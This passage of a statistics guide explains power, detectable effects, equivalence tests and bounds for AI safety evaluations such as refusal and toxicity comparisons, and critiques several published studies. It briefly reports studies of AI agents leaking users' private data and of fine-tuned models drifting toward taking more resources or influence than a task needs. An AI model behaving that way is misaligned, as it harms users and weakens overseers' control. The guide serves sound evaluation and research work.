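The other settings matter less. A one-sided test uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, which lowers the minimum detectable effect with the 120 prompts from 10.3 to 9.2 points. Raising the power of the two-sided test from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28, which increases the minimum detectable effect from 10.3 to 11.9 points.

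### Toxicity and hate scores

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs a different calculation because it uses ranks. The statistician Gottfried Noether published a simple sample-size formula for it in 1987. In terms of the rank-biserial correlation r, it becomes:

m ≈ 10.5 / r²

Here m is the number of non-zero pairs. The formula follows from the standard deviation of r when the change has no effect, which is close to √(4/(3m)) unless m is very small. For 80% power, the true r must be about 2.8 of these standard deviations from zero. Setting r = 2.8 × √(4/(3m)) and solving for m gives 2.8² × 4/3, or about 10.5, divided by r².

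| True r | Non-zero pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 262 |
| 0.1 | 1,047 |

These are numbers of pairs with a non-zero difference, not numbers of prompts. If only one prompt in ten changes its score, detecting an r of 0.3 takes about 1,170 prompts.

The formula assumes that r varies as much when there is a real effect as when there is none, which is reasonable for small effects but not for large ones. For the ten non-zero pairs in the toxicity example, it gives a minimum detectable r of 1.02, which is impossible. An exact calculation is feasible with so few pairs. The test is significant if the decreases have a rank sum of 8 or less, which is true of only 25 of the 1,024 combinations of signs. If each change has a 93% chance of being an increase, whatever its size, the true r is about 0.85 and the power is about 80%. If that chance were 80%, the power would be only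 41%.

For a test of average toxicity, the evaluator can again multiply the standard error by a constant, but with only 12 prompts the multiplier for a t-test is about 3.1 instead of 2.8. The standard error is 0.029, so the 12 prompts could detect an average increase of about 0.09. The observed increase was 0.058.

#### Simulating power when many scores are zero

When many differences are zero, or the scores have many ties, a simulation based on pilot data is more reliable than the formula:

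1. Draw as many differences as the planned study has prompts, at random from the pilot and with repeats allowed. If the prompts come in related groups, draw whole groups.
2. Leave the zeros alone. Keep the size of every other difference, but make it an increase with a chosen probability, such as 65%, and otherwise a decrease.
3. Run the planned test, including the planned treatment of zeros, and record whether it is significant.
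4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

A 65% chance of an increase corresponds to a true r of 0.3. Setting the chance to 50% gives the test's false positive rate, which should be no more than about 5%. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of the power estimate is at most half a percentage point.

Changing the signs of the differences simulates an effect while keeping the zeros at zero, so most prompts still give the same result. Adding a positive constant to every difference would turn all the zeros into increases. In the earlier variation with 110 zeros among 120 differences, adding just 0.01 would create at least 110 increases, and the test would appear to have nearly perfect power.

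The simulation also allows for variation in the number of non-zero pairs. If one prompt in 12 changes its score, samples of 120 prompts contain ten non-zero pairs on average. But about 6% of samples contain five or fewer, and in those no exact two-sided test can reach significance.

An evaluator who is mainly worried about a rare but severe failure can simulate it by adding a large increase to the differences for 2% of the prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. In a study of 120 prompts, that would affect two or three on average. A signed-rank test would almost never detect this change, so the evaluator would need a larger sample or prompts that provoke the failure more often.

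### More responses or more prompts

Collecting several responses per prompt reduces answer noise, which also lowers the minimum detectable effect. Miller gives a formula for the average difference between two models. If both models answer every question K times, it is:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[ (ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K) / n ]

Here ω² (omega squared) is the variance across questions of the average difference between the models' scores, and σ²A and σ²B are the variances of each model's score over repeated responses to the same question, averaged across questions. In Miller's invented example, there are 198 questions, ω² is 1/9, and σ²A and σ²B are both 1/6. Increasing the number of responses per question from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

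Most of the improvement comes from the first few responses. By the same formula, the minimum detectable effect falls to 10.5 points with two responses per question and to 8.8 with four. No number of responses can lower it below 6.6 points, the level set by prompt noise.

An evaluator could get the same precision from fewer responses by using more questions. About 610 questions with one response each would be as precise as 198 questions with ten, and each model would produce 610 responses instead of 1,980. Extra responses are most useful when the evaluator can't get additional suitable questions. Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even without answer noise, and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000.

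(Miller's value for ω² repeats the arithmetic slip in the worked case on pairing. The correct value, 1/12, gives minimum detectable effects of 12.9 and 6.8 points, and 727 questions instead of 969.)

### What published safety evaluations could detect

Large reductions in harm can be hard to detect when harmful responses are already rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculates the power of eight safety suites to detect a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100; HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. However, when the starting rate is 8%, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving.

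These calculations are about sample size, not the quality of the suites. Kaur applies the same assumed harm rates to every suite, although XSTest's 250 harmless prompts measure excessive refusal and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur's calculation also assumes that each model gets a separate sample of prompts. Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed or not reduce it at all, depending on whether the two models fail on the same prompts. If their failures are unrelated, about 1.5% of pairs are discordant, and the paired formula still gives about 4,670 prompts. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails. Then only 0.5% of pairs are discordant, all favoring the safer model, and the number needed falls to about 1,570.

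The exact test helps explain that number, because it needs at least six discordant pairs in the same direction to reach significance. A sample of 1,570 prompts would contain about eight such pairs on average and at least six about 80% of the time. HarmBench's 400 prompts would contain only two on average, so a paired exact test would almost never detect the improvement. Kaur's estimate of 18.7% is higher partly because the simulation uses a one-sided normal approximation, which is doubtful with so few harmful responses. Under that approximation, 3 harmful responses against 0 would be significant, but the exact one-sided p-value for three discordant pairs in the same direction is 0.125.

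#### A sample size set in advance

Some evaluators plan their sample size before collecting data. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer that detects signs of self-harm or violence in a conversation and guides the model's response. Psychologists judged whether each model responded appropriately with and without it. The researchers had no pilot data, so they planned for McNemar's test and a minimum meaningful effect of 0.20 on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between two rates. Near a rate of 50%, this is a change of about 10 percentage points. They calculated that they needed at least 197 conversations containing risk for each model.

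Areias and colleagues do not state what share of pairs they expected to be discordant. Their figure of 197 matches a formula for comparing a single rate with a fixed value. With McNemar's test, 197 pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point change if about 25% of pairs were discordant, but nearly 400 would be needed if 50% were. The final data contained 499 conversations with risk across both models. If that total counts the versions with and without the safety layer separately, as the description suggests, there were only about 125 pairs per model.

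The effects were much larger than the planned minimum. The estimated probability of an appropriate response rose by 59.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 25.6 points for GPT-5-chat. The interval for GPT-5-chat ran from 7.2 to 50.0 points, so the study established an improvement but did not measure its size precisely.

#### Detectable effects published with the results

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether AI agents disclose private information while using someone's apps, and it reports the minimum effects the evaluation could detect. With all 117 scenarios, the reported minimum is a difference of 11.7 points in the rate of leaks. For the smallest category, with 18 scenarios, it is 26.1 points. This is a reason not to make much of differences between categories, and Goel and Gurevych treat those comparisons as descriptive.

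The paper's minimum detectable differences are probably too small for some comparisons. The paper describes a test for two separate samples, but its numbers match a one-sample formula, and two separate samples of 117 would give about 16 points. Every agent faced the same scenarios, so the correct figure depends on the share of discordant pairs. It is 11.7 points if about 21% of pairs are discordant and 16.2 points if 40% are. The main result holds in either case, since the agents' leak rates ranged from 13.7% to 98.3%.

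### Missed and exaggerated effects

When power is low, most real effects fail to reach significance. The estimates that do reach it tend to exaggerate the true effect, as Jarmak also warns, because only a large estimate can pass the significance threshold in a small study. Some even have the wrong sign. In a 2014 paper, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors.

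The refusal example shows how this happens. With 120 prompts and 20 discordant pairs, the exact test is significant only if the split is at least 15 to 5, which means an estimated change of at least 8.3 points. If the true loss is 5 points, every significant result must therefore be wrong by at least 3.3 points. The following table gives the exact probabilities for several true losses:

| True loss of refusals | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Significant results with the wrong sign |
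|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.9% | 9.0 points | 22% |
| 2 points | 7.1% | 9.1 points | 7% |
| 5 points | 25% | 9.5 points | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 80% | 11.1 points | Almost none |

If the true loss is 1 point, significant estimates are about nine times too large on average, and more than one in five of them would wrongly show model B refusing more harmful requests rather than fewer. At 80% power, significant estimates are only about 11% too large on average.

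This is a particular problem when developers run many small comparisons and report the significant ones. Each p-value may be correct, but the published effects will be too large on average. A follow-up study sized using one of these effects will have too few prompts. If the true loss is 5 points but the developer plans for the 9.5 points found in a typical significant result, the formula gives 143 prompts instead of 521. The follow-up would have only about a 31% chance of detecting the real loss.

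### A refusal test that was too small

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how a small refusal test nearly led them to report a loss of safety. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One method kept solutions that reached the known correct answer, and another kept those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. They also tested whether this training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

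The first test had ten prompts. The refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points after training with the first method, which fitted earlier reports that self-training can weaken safety. However, the rate didn't fall steadily over the rounds of training, and with ten prompts, a 10-point drop is equivalent to losing the refusals on one prompt.

They then wrote a larger test with 50 prompts on subjects such as fraud, violence and self-harm, and collected four responses to each. The scorer counted a response as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters, so it could miss a polite deflection. Xu and colleagues ran the test three times on the same saved models. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals where available:

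| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the correct answer | −5.0 | −1.0 (−8.5 to 6.5) | −0.5 (−6.8 to 5.8) |
| Solutions with the majority answer | −1.5 | −11.5 (−19.6 to −3.4) | −0.5 (−8.0 to 7.0) |

The original 10-point drop did not reappear. With the second training method, one run showed a significant drop of 11.5 points, but the runs before and after it showed almost no change. The models were identical in all three runs, so the differences came only from randomness in the responses. If Xu and colleagues had stopped after the second run, they could have published a finding of significant safety loss.

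Xu and colleagues averaged the four responses to each prompt before calculating the intervals. Those intervals imply standard errors of 3.2 to 4.1 points for the change, and multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 9 to 12 points. The test was about as sensitive as the one in the refusal example, which used 120 single responses per model. With ten prompts and four responses to each, the minimum detectable effect would have been roughly 20 to 26 points, far more than the drop that started the investigation.

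Xu and colleagues conclude that any change in refusals is smaller than about 11 points, and they decline to claim that the training was harmless. This bound is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the minimum detectable effect, and a test with 80% power would still miss a true 11-point drop one time in five. The interval from the significant run also extends to a drop of 19.6 points.

The results are also compatible with a smaller loss. The three changes for the second method average −4.5 points. If that were the true change, two of the runs would have failed to detect it and the significant one would have overestimated it by a factor of about 2.6. Xu and colleagues say that settling the question would take several times as many prompts, rather than more responses to the same 50.

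In another part of the study, they decided against repeating a comparison on a second model because a power calculation showed that the sample would be too small. The comparison measured how often two training methods made the model lose or gain the ability to solve particular problems, and it required about 249 such changes per method. A pilot with 112 problems had produced 24, and the second model would have yielded only 60 to 90 within their budget. They stated that they had not tested whether the results held for other models.

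### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power of the test by assuming that the observed effect is the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of such calculations to interpret results "fundamentally flawed". The result, known as observed power, adds no information because the p-value already determines it. For a two-sided test based on the normal distribution:

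observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

Here z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, and Φ (phi) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The p-value depends only on the size of z, so each p-value has exactly one observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 47% |
| 0.115 | 35% |
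| 0.50 | 10% |

A non-significant result always has observed power below about 50%, so citing low observed power to explain the result only restates that it was non-significant.

Observed power can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Data with a p-value of 0.06 fit the assumption of no effect less well than data with a p-value of 0.50, but their observed power is higher, at 47% instead of 10%. Some researchers treat a non-significant result as better evidence of no effect when the power was high, so they would wrongly take the p-value of 0.06 as the stronger evidence.

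The same calculation is equally redundant for significant results. Goel and Gurevych report a "retrospective power" of at least 99.7% for their main comparisons, based on the differences they observed, which adds nothing to the finding that those differences were highly significant. Their minimum detectable effects are more useful because they depend on the number of scenarios, not on which agent happened to leak more.

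Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that criticism of observed power does not apply to every power calculation made after data collection. The problem is using the observed effect size. In the refusal example, the developer can still calculate that 120 prompts had about a 25% chance of detecting a 5-point loss, because the 5 points come from the decision about releasing model B. The developer can also reasonably take the share of discordant pairs from the results, since this share measures the noise and not the direction of the change.

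The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* says that some retrospective calculations may help plan the sample size of a future study, but that they do not describe the power of the study that supplied the data. Even for planning, it is safer to use the smallest change that matters than the observed effect. Basing the sample size on the observed loss of 6.7 points would give a new study of about 290 prompts, which would have only about a 56% chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points.

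## Interpreting a non-significant result

McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.115 for the refusal example, so the developer cannot reject the hypothesis that the change did not affect refusals. This does not show that the hypothesis is true. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned medical researchers about this mistake and described it as a far greater problem than treating a significant but trivial difference as important. In an editorial with the same title, Alderson (2004) recalls that Altman and Bland also objected to calling studies with non-significant results "negative", because the studies may have been too small to exclude important differences.

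*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that small samples make non-significant results more likely without making two treatments more alike. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticize large replication projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat had non-significant results. Researchers can almost always meet this criterion by making the samples small enough.

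*Statistical significance and its critics* defends significance testing, but it too rejects inferring "no effect" from a non-significant result, because anyone who routinely did so would miss many real effects. In the refusal example, the developer would miss a true loss of 5 percentage points about three times in four.

### Reading the interval

"No significant difference" can describe three quite different findings: a change too small to matter, a result too imprecise to tell, or a probable change that missed the threshold. The confidence interval helps to tell them apart. The table applies the developer's 5-point threshold, in either direction, to the refusal example and two other invented results:

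| Prompts | Refusals lost and gained | Exact p | Change in points | 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 52 and 48 | 0.76 | −0.3 | −2.0 to +1.3 | Too small to matter |
| 40 | 4 and 3 | 1.00 | −2.5 | −15.4 to +10.4 | Too imprecise to tell |
| 120 | 14 and 6 | 0.115 | −6.7 | −13.9 to +0.5 | Probable loss that missed the threshold |

The p-values are a poor guide to how informative these tests are. The 40-prompt test has the highest p-value but is the least informative of the three, because its interval includes both a serious loss of refusals and a large gain. The interval for the 1,200-prompt test excludes any change of more than 2 points.

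In the refusal example, the interval runs from a loss of 13.9 points to a gain of 0.5. Model B could be refusing about 14 fewer of every 100 harmful requests than model A, or about as many. The best estimate, a loss of 6.7 points, is larger than the change the developer cares about. This result is also imprecise, and there is no sharp line between an imprecise result and a probable loss. But readers should know that nearly all of the interval is below zero.

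Medical researchers have often ignored the confidence intervals they report. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) discusses a trial of adenoidectomy (surgical removal of the adenoids) to prevent ear infections in children. The investigators concluded that the operation was not effective and could not be recommended, although their 95% interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. They had been looking for a 25% reduction, so the right conclusion depends partly on whether a smaller benefit would also have been worthwhile.

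### Intervals for small samples

The interval in the refusal example uses the normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* advises against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly in its comparisons. Bayesian intervals and frequentist methods designed for small samples were much more reliable.

For paired yes-or-no scores, a good choice is an interval that the statistician Robert Newcombe published in 1998. The calculation starts with a separate interval for each model's refusal rate, using Wilson's method, which works well in small samples and keeps each interval between 0% and 100%. It then combines the two intervals, allowing for the correlation between the models' scores. In the refusal example, Newcombe's interval is about −14.3 to +0.8 points, so the conclusion is the same.

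The choice of interval method matters more when there are few discordant pairs. If both models refuse all 120 prompts, every paired difference is zero, and so is the standard error. The normal approximation then gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly rules out any difference between the models. Newcombe's interval is −3.1 to +3.1 points.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as some margin, so a significant result is evidence that the difference is smaller. The usual method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". With a margin of 5 points, it has four steps in the refusal example:

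1. Assume that B's true refusal rate is at least 5 points lower than A's. The observed change, −6.7, would have to be well above −5 to contradict this. It is below −5, so the p-value is 0.67.
2. Assume that B's true rate is at least 5 points higher. The observed change is 11.7 points below +5, or about 3.2 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.0008.
3. Take the larger p-value, since both assumptions have to fail.
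4. Compare it with 0.05. At 0.67, the test does not show equivalence.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. The two models are equivalent at the 0.05 level if the whole interval is inside the margin. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. In the refusal example, the interval is −12.7 to −0.6, which extends far beyond −5.

A non-inferiority test uses only the side on which B would be worse. For harmful prompts this is step 1, so the example does not show non-inferiority either. For harmless prompts the direction is reversed, because more refusals would be worse.

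The 90% interval also excludes zero, but the 95% interval includes it, so the two-sided test is still not significant at the 0.05 level. Using the 90% interval amounts to a one-sided test at that level, which the developer would have had to choose beforehand.

For toxicity scores, a test for equivalence can use the interval around the Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the typical change. For the 12 toxicity prompts, the 90% interval is about 0.00 to 0.11, which extends past a margin of 0.05, so those prompts do not show equivalence. The margin should be in the scorer's units rather than a rank-biserial correlation, which can be 1 even when every change is trivial.

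#### How many prompts equivalence takes

With 120 prompts and 20 discordant pairs, the developer could not have shown equivalence within 5 points whatever the result. Even a perfectly even split, with 10 refusals lost and 10 gained, would give a 90% interval of about −6.1 to +6.1. The number of prompts needed for 80% power, if the true change is zero, is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × ψ / margin²

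As before, ψ is the share of discordant pairs. The value 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the test can fail on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% risk of failure. A non-inferiority test has only one side and keeps 0.84. If one pair in six is discordant, as in the refusal example, the numbers are:

| Margin | Prompts for equivalence | Prompts for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 143 | 104 |
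| 5 points | 571 | 413 |
| 3 points | 1,586 | 1,145 |
| 2 points | 3,569 | 2,577 |

These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume that the change had no effect. If model B's true refusal rate is 2 percentage points lower than A's, showing that B is no more than 5 points worse takes about 1,140 prompts instead of 413, because the true difference is only 3 points from the margin.

### Choosing the margin

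The margin is a judgment about harm, so the people responsible for the release decision should set it, with advice from experts on the harm in question. A statistician can explain what a margin implies but cannot calculate the right one. A 5-point margin might be acceptable for requests for mild insults but not for requests for instructions on making a weapon.

The right margin also depends on the starting rate. If model A refuses 98% of harmful requests, a loss of only 3 points more than doubles the share that the model answers, from 2% to 5%. A margin for rare failures may need to be a fraction of a point, which requires far more prompts.

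The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. A developer who looked at the refusal data first could choose a margin of 13 points and report that the two models were equivalent. Publicly registering the margin before the test makes this harder to do unnoticed.

Small losses can also accumulate over repeated comparisons. If each new version only has to be within 5 points of the previous one, four updates could add up to a loss of nearly 20 points, even though every version passes its test. Comparing each version with the same reference model prevents this.

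### Equivalence tests in published evaluations

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold, which is software that organizes a model's work, for example by letting it use tools or splitting a task into parts. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. Gringras preregistered an equivalence margin of 2 points.

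| Scaffold | Change in safe responses | 90% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using tools | −0.8 points | −1.19 to −0.30 | 0.017 |
| Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer | −0.8 points | −1.37 to −0.28 | 0.017 |

Both effects are significant, and both intervals are inside the margin. There was probably a small average loss of safety, roughly one more unsafe response in every 120 to 130. The third scaffold, which splits each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points, so it was clearly not equivalent.

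Equivalence on average does not extend to every model or benchmark. With the multi-agent scaffold, GPT-5.2 lost 3.9 points and Llama 4 gained 3.8, which largely canceled out. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence.

#### Neither significant nor equivalent

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models leave important information out of medical answers. For each scenario, a physician listed the six to eight actions a good answer should include. Models included 72.1% of the actions that conflict with typical safety training, such as giving a patient a schedule for coming off a sedative, and 69.8% of those that do not, such as warning that stopping suddenly is dangerous.

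The difference was not significant (p = 0.200), and an equivalence test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.23; 90% interval −9.8 to 7.8 points). The study therefore does not show whether there was a meaningful difference. The significance test covered 50 scenarios and the equivalence test only 16, which is why the interval is centered on −1.0 rather than the observed difference of 2.3.

Another hypothesis in the study was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between what they told doctors and what they told patients. The rank correlation across five models was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to 0.85. With only five models, the correlation had to be above 0.90 to be significant, so this test had almost no chance of showing whether the hypothesis was true or false.

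The same study used a non-inferiority rule for six scenarios in which caution was the right response. The target was an average omission score of 1 or less, on a scale from 0 to 4 where higher is worse. The rule allowed a margin of half a point, so the upper end of the interval could be no higher than 1.5. The average was 1.15, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.37. The models therefore passed the rule but missed the target.

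#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose the next words for the larger one to check. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether an unsafe draft model could make the larger model's output less safe. The study compared responses to the same prompts with and without speculative decoding, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin.

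The two exceptions are artifacts of the normal approximation. Both were on tests of general ability where the model reportedly scored 100% under both conditions, so the standard error was zero and the calculation broke down. Newcombe's 90% intervals for the 200 and 285 questions in those tests would be about ±1.3 and ±0.9 points, well inside the margin. (Perfect scores would be surprising for models this small, so the scoring itself deserves a check.)

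Kadadekar also gives a minimum detectable effect of 7.4 to 8.3 points, which seems to contradict equivalence within 3 points, probably because the calculation ignores the pairing. In one set of comparisons, only 2 to 4 of 953 pairs were discordant for each combination of models, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 points.

The data do not support some of the other equivalence results. In a repeat of the comparison with a different number format, one model's safety score on jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) rose from 40.8% to 43.5%. The paper lists this 2.7-point change as equivalent within 3 points. That would require the 90% interval to extend no more than 0.3 points above the estimate, which would take at least 7,900 pairs, but that combination of models produced only 4,006 responses across all tasks.

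The study's best evidence is a direct comparison of outputs, which does not depend on an equivalence test. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, so that on its own it refused only 2% of harmful prompts instead of 93%. With this draft model, all 4,006 of the larger model's responses were byte-for-byte identical to those it gave with the normal draft model. This is expected from the method's design when the larger model always picks its most likely next word, as it did here. The result does not extend to higher temperatures.

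#### Nulls with a stated sensitivity

Researchers who don't run an equivalence test can still report how large an effect their study would probably have detected. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, examined batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. This can slightly change the model's arithmetic and, occasionally, its answer. In one part of the study, Kadadekar found no overall effect on safety from the other requests in a batch, but reported a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 points and explicitly did not rule out smaller effects.

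There may be a small effect, since 28 of the 31 responses that changed between safe and unsafe became unsafe. If these were independent discordant pairs, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.00001. They are not fully independent, because they come from three conditions of the same experiment, but the strongest condition alone had p = 0.006. Kadadekar also reports non-significant McNemar tests, which are hard to reconcile with such a lopsided split unless the tests also counted other changes.

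The sensitivity of 4.7 points describes the study's ability to detect large changes in the overall rate. A paired test can detect much smaller changes if nearly all of them go in the same direction. The experiment may also have underestimated the effect, because Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the server had processed the requests together.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a bound with each null result, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Readers can compare this bound with their own margin. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Both versions answered questions about whether they would take more resources or influence than a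 task required.

When the models could reason before answering, the harmful training lowered the rate of acceptable answers by 1.2 points, and the bound was ±3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same two models differed by 30 points. The bound applied only to the setting with reasoning on, so a developer who took it to cover the model in general would have missed the much larger difference.

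Kaplan also notes that the ±3 bound leaves out differences of up to about 3 points between servers, so it understates the total uncertainty. The study's 5-point reference margin was a planning threshold that Kaplan had not formally fixed before the measurements. For several comparisons with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the data could not exclude a 5-point change, and Kaplan says those results mean only that the test detected nothing.

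### When there are no harmful outputs

If a model produces no harmful outputs at all, its true rate of harm may still be above zero. The exact upper limit comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. A model with a true rate p produces no harmful outputs in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

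upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. With no harmful outputs in 120 prompts, the 95% upper limit is about 2.5%. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The same rule works for pairs. If two models give the same result on all 120 prompts, the share of prompts on which they differ is probably below 2.5%, and the change in rate cannot be larger than that share. Ruling out a 3-point change this way takes 99 prompts with no disagreements. The speculative decoding study had only 50 prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so even perfect agreement on those could not rule out differences on up to 5.8% of prompts.

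*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also works out how many prompts a clean result needs to support stronger claims. The columns below are harm rates that an evaluator might want to rule out:

| Claim from a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated upper limit | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds shift toward safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
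| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift toward safety by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift toward safety by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare the harm rate at the top of the column with half that rate, so "safety" there means the lower rate, not a rate of zero. For example, a clean result on 458 prompts makes a rate of 0.5% ten times more likely, relative to a rate of 1%, than it was before.

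AdvBench is large enough to support a tenfold shift in the odds at a harm rate of 1%. At 0.1%, a model would still have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts, so a clean result is weak evidence. At 0.001%, even 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical maximum, would not shift the odds by a factor of 2. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare, such as tests by skilled attackers whose methods reliably succeed against unsafe models and fail against safe ones.

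All these numbers depend on the prompts being independent, and they apply only to prompts like those in the test. A report also has to make clear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur describes a result from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the evaluators had collected five responses to each prompt, and the report did not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

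A small difference between two low rates needs the same caution. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond more like a good therapist, and they conclude that the training does not compromise safety. The trained model gave 3 toxic responses to 600 questions, and the original model gave 7. If no question drew a toxic response from both models, Newcombe's 95% interval for the change is about −1.9 to +0.5 percentage points, which excludes a large increase in percentage points. But the original rate was 1.2%, so an increase of half a point would mean about 40% more toxic responses. Whether that would be acceptable depends on the margin.

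### Bayes factors

Intervals and equivalence tests help judge whether a change is large enough to matter. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends likelihood ratios and Bayes factors for judging whether there is any effect at all. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there was no change, divided by their probability if there was one. A value of 5 means the data are five times more probable if there was no change, and a value of 0.2 means they are five times more probable if there was one.

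The difficulty is that "there was a change" does not predict any particular result. The evaluator has to specify which changes are plausible and how plausible each one is, and this choice, called the prior, can determine the answer. If losses and gains are equally likely, the refusal example's split of 14 losses to 6 gains has a probability of 0.037. The table compares this with three different assumptions about the true share of losses, each of which treats all values in its range as equally likely:

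| True share of losses if there was a change | Probability of 14 losses | Bayes factor for no change |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 0.048 | 0.78 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 100% | 0.092 | 0.40 |
| Anywhere from 90% to 100% | 0.0016 | 24 |

With the first prior, the data provide almost no evidence either way. With the second, which assumes that the change could only reduce refusals, they favor a loss by about 2.5 to 1. With the third, they appear to strongly support no change, but only because that prior predicted a much more lopsided result. An evaluator should therefore choose the prior before seeing the data, justify it, and show how the result varies with other reasonable choices.

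A Bayes factor doesn't give the probability of a change by itself. The evaluator has to multiply it by the odds before the test, then convert the resulting odds to a probability. With the second prior, a developer who considered a loss and no change equally likely before the test would now put the probability of a loss at about 71%. This is a reason to investigate further, but it is far from proof.

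Small samples cannot provide much evidence for the null hypothesis by this method either. If the 20 discordant pairs had split 10 to 10, the first prior would give a Bayes factor of only 3.7. An even split of 100 pairs would give 8.

For most release decisions, the interval and the margin are more useful than a test for any change at all. Fine-tuning almost always changes a model's behavior at least slightly, so the hypothesis of exactly no change is rarely plausible, and rejecting it does not show that the change matters. Speculative decoding at temperature zero is an exception, because in theory the output should be identical.

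Prior beliefs can also determine how strong the evidence from a clean result needs to be. In Kaur's method, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor equal to the prior odds that the model is unsafe, multiplied by how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If the odds are even and a bad release would be 100 times worse, the factor is 100. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% then takes 915 prompts without a harmful output.

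### Wording the result

*Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 63 statements in paper abstracts that interpreted non-significant results. In 18 (29%), the authors claimed there was no effect, for example that partial rewards do "not improve training efficacy". The other 45 used more cautious language, such as "may not be an important driver".

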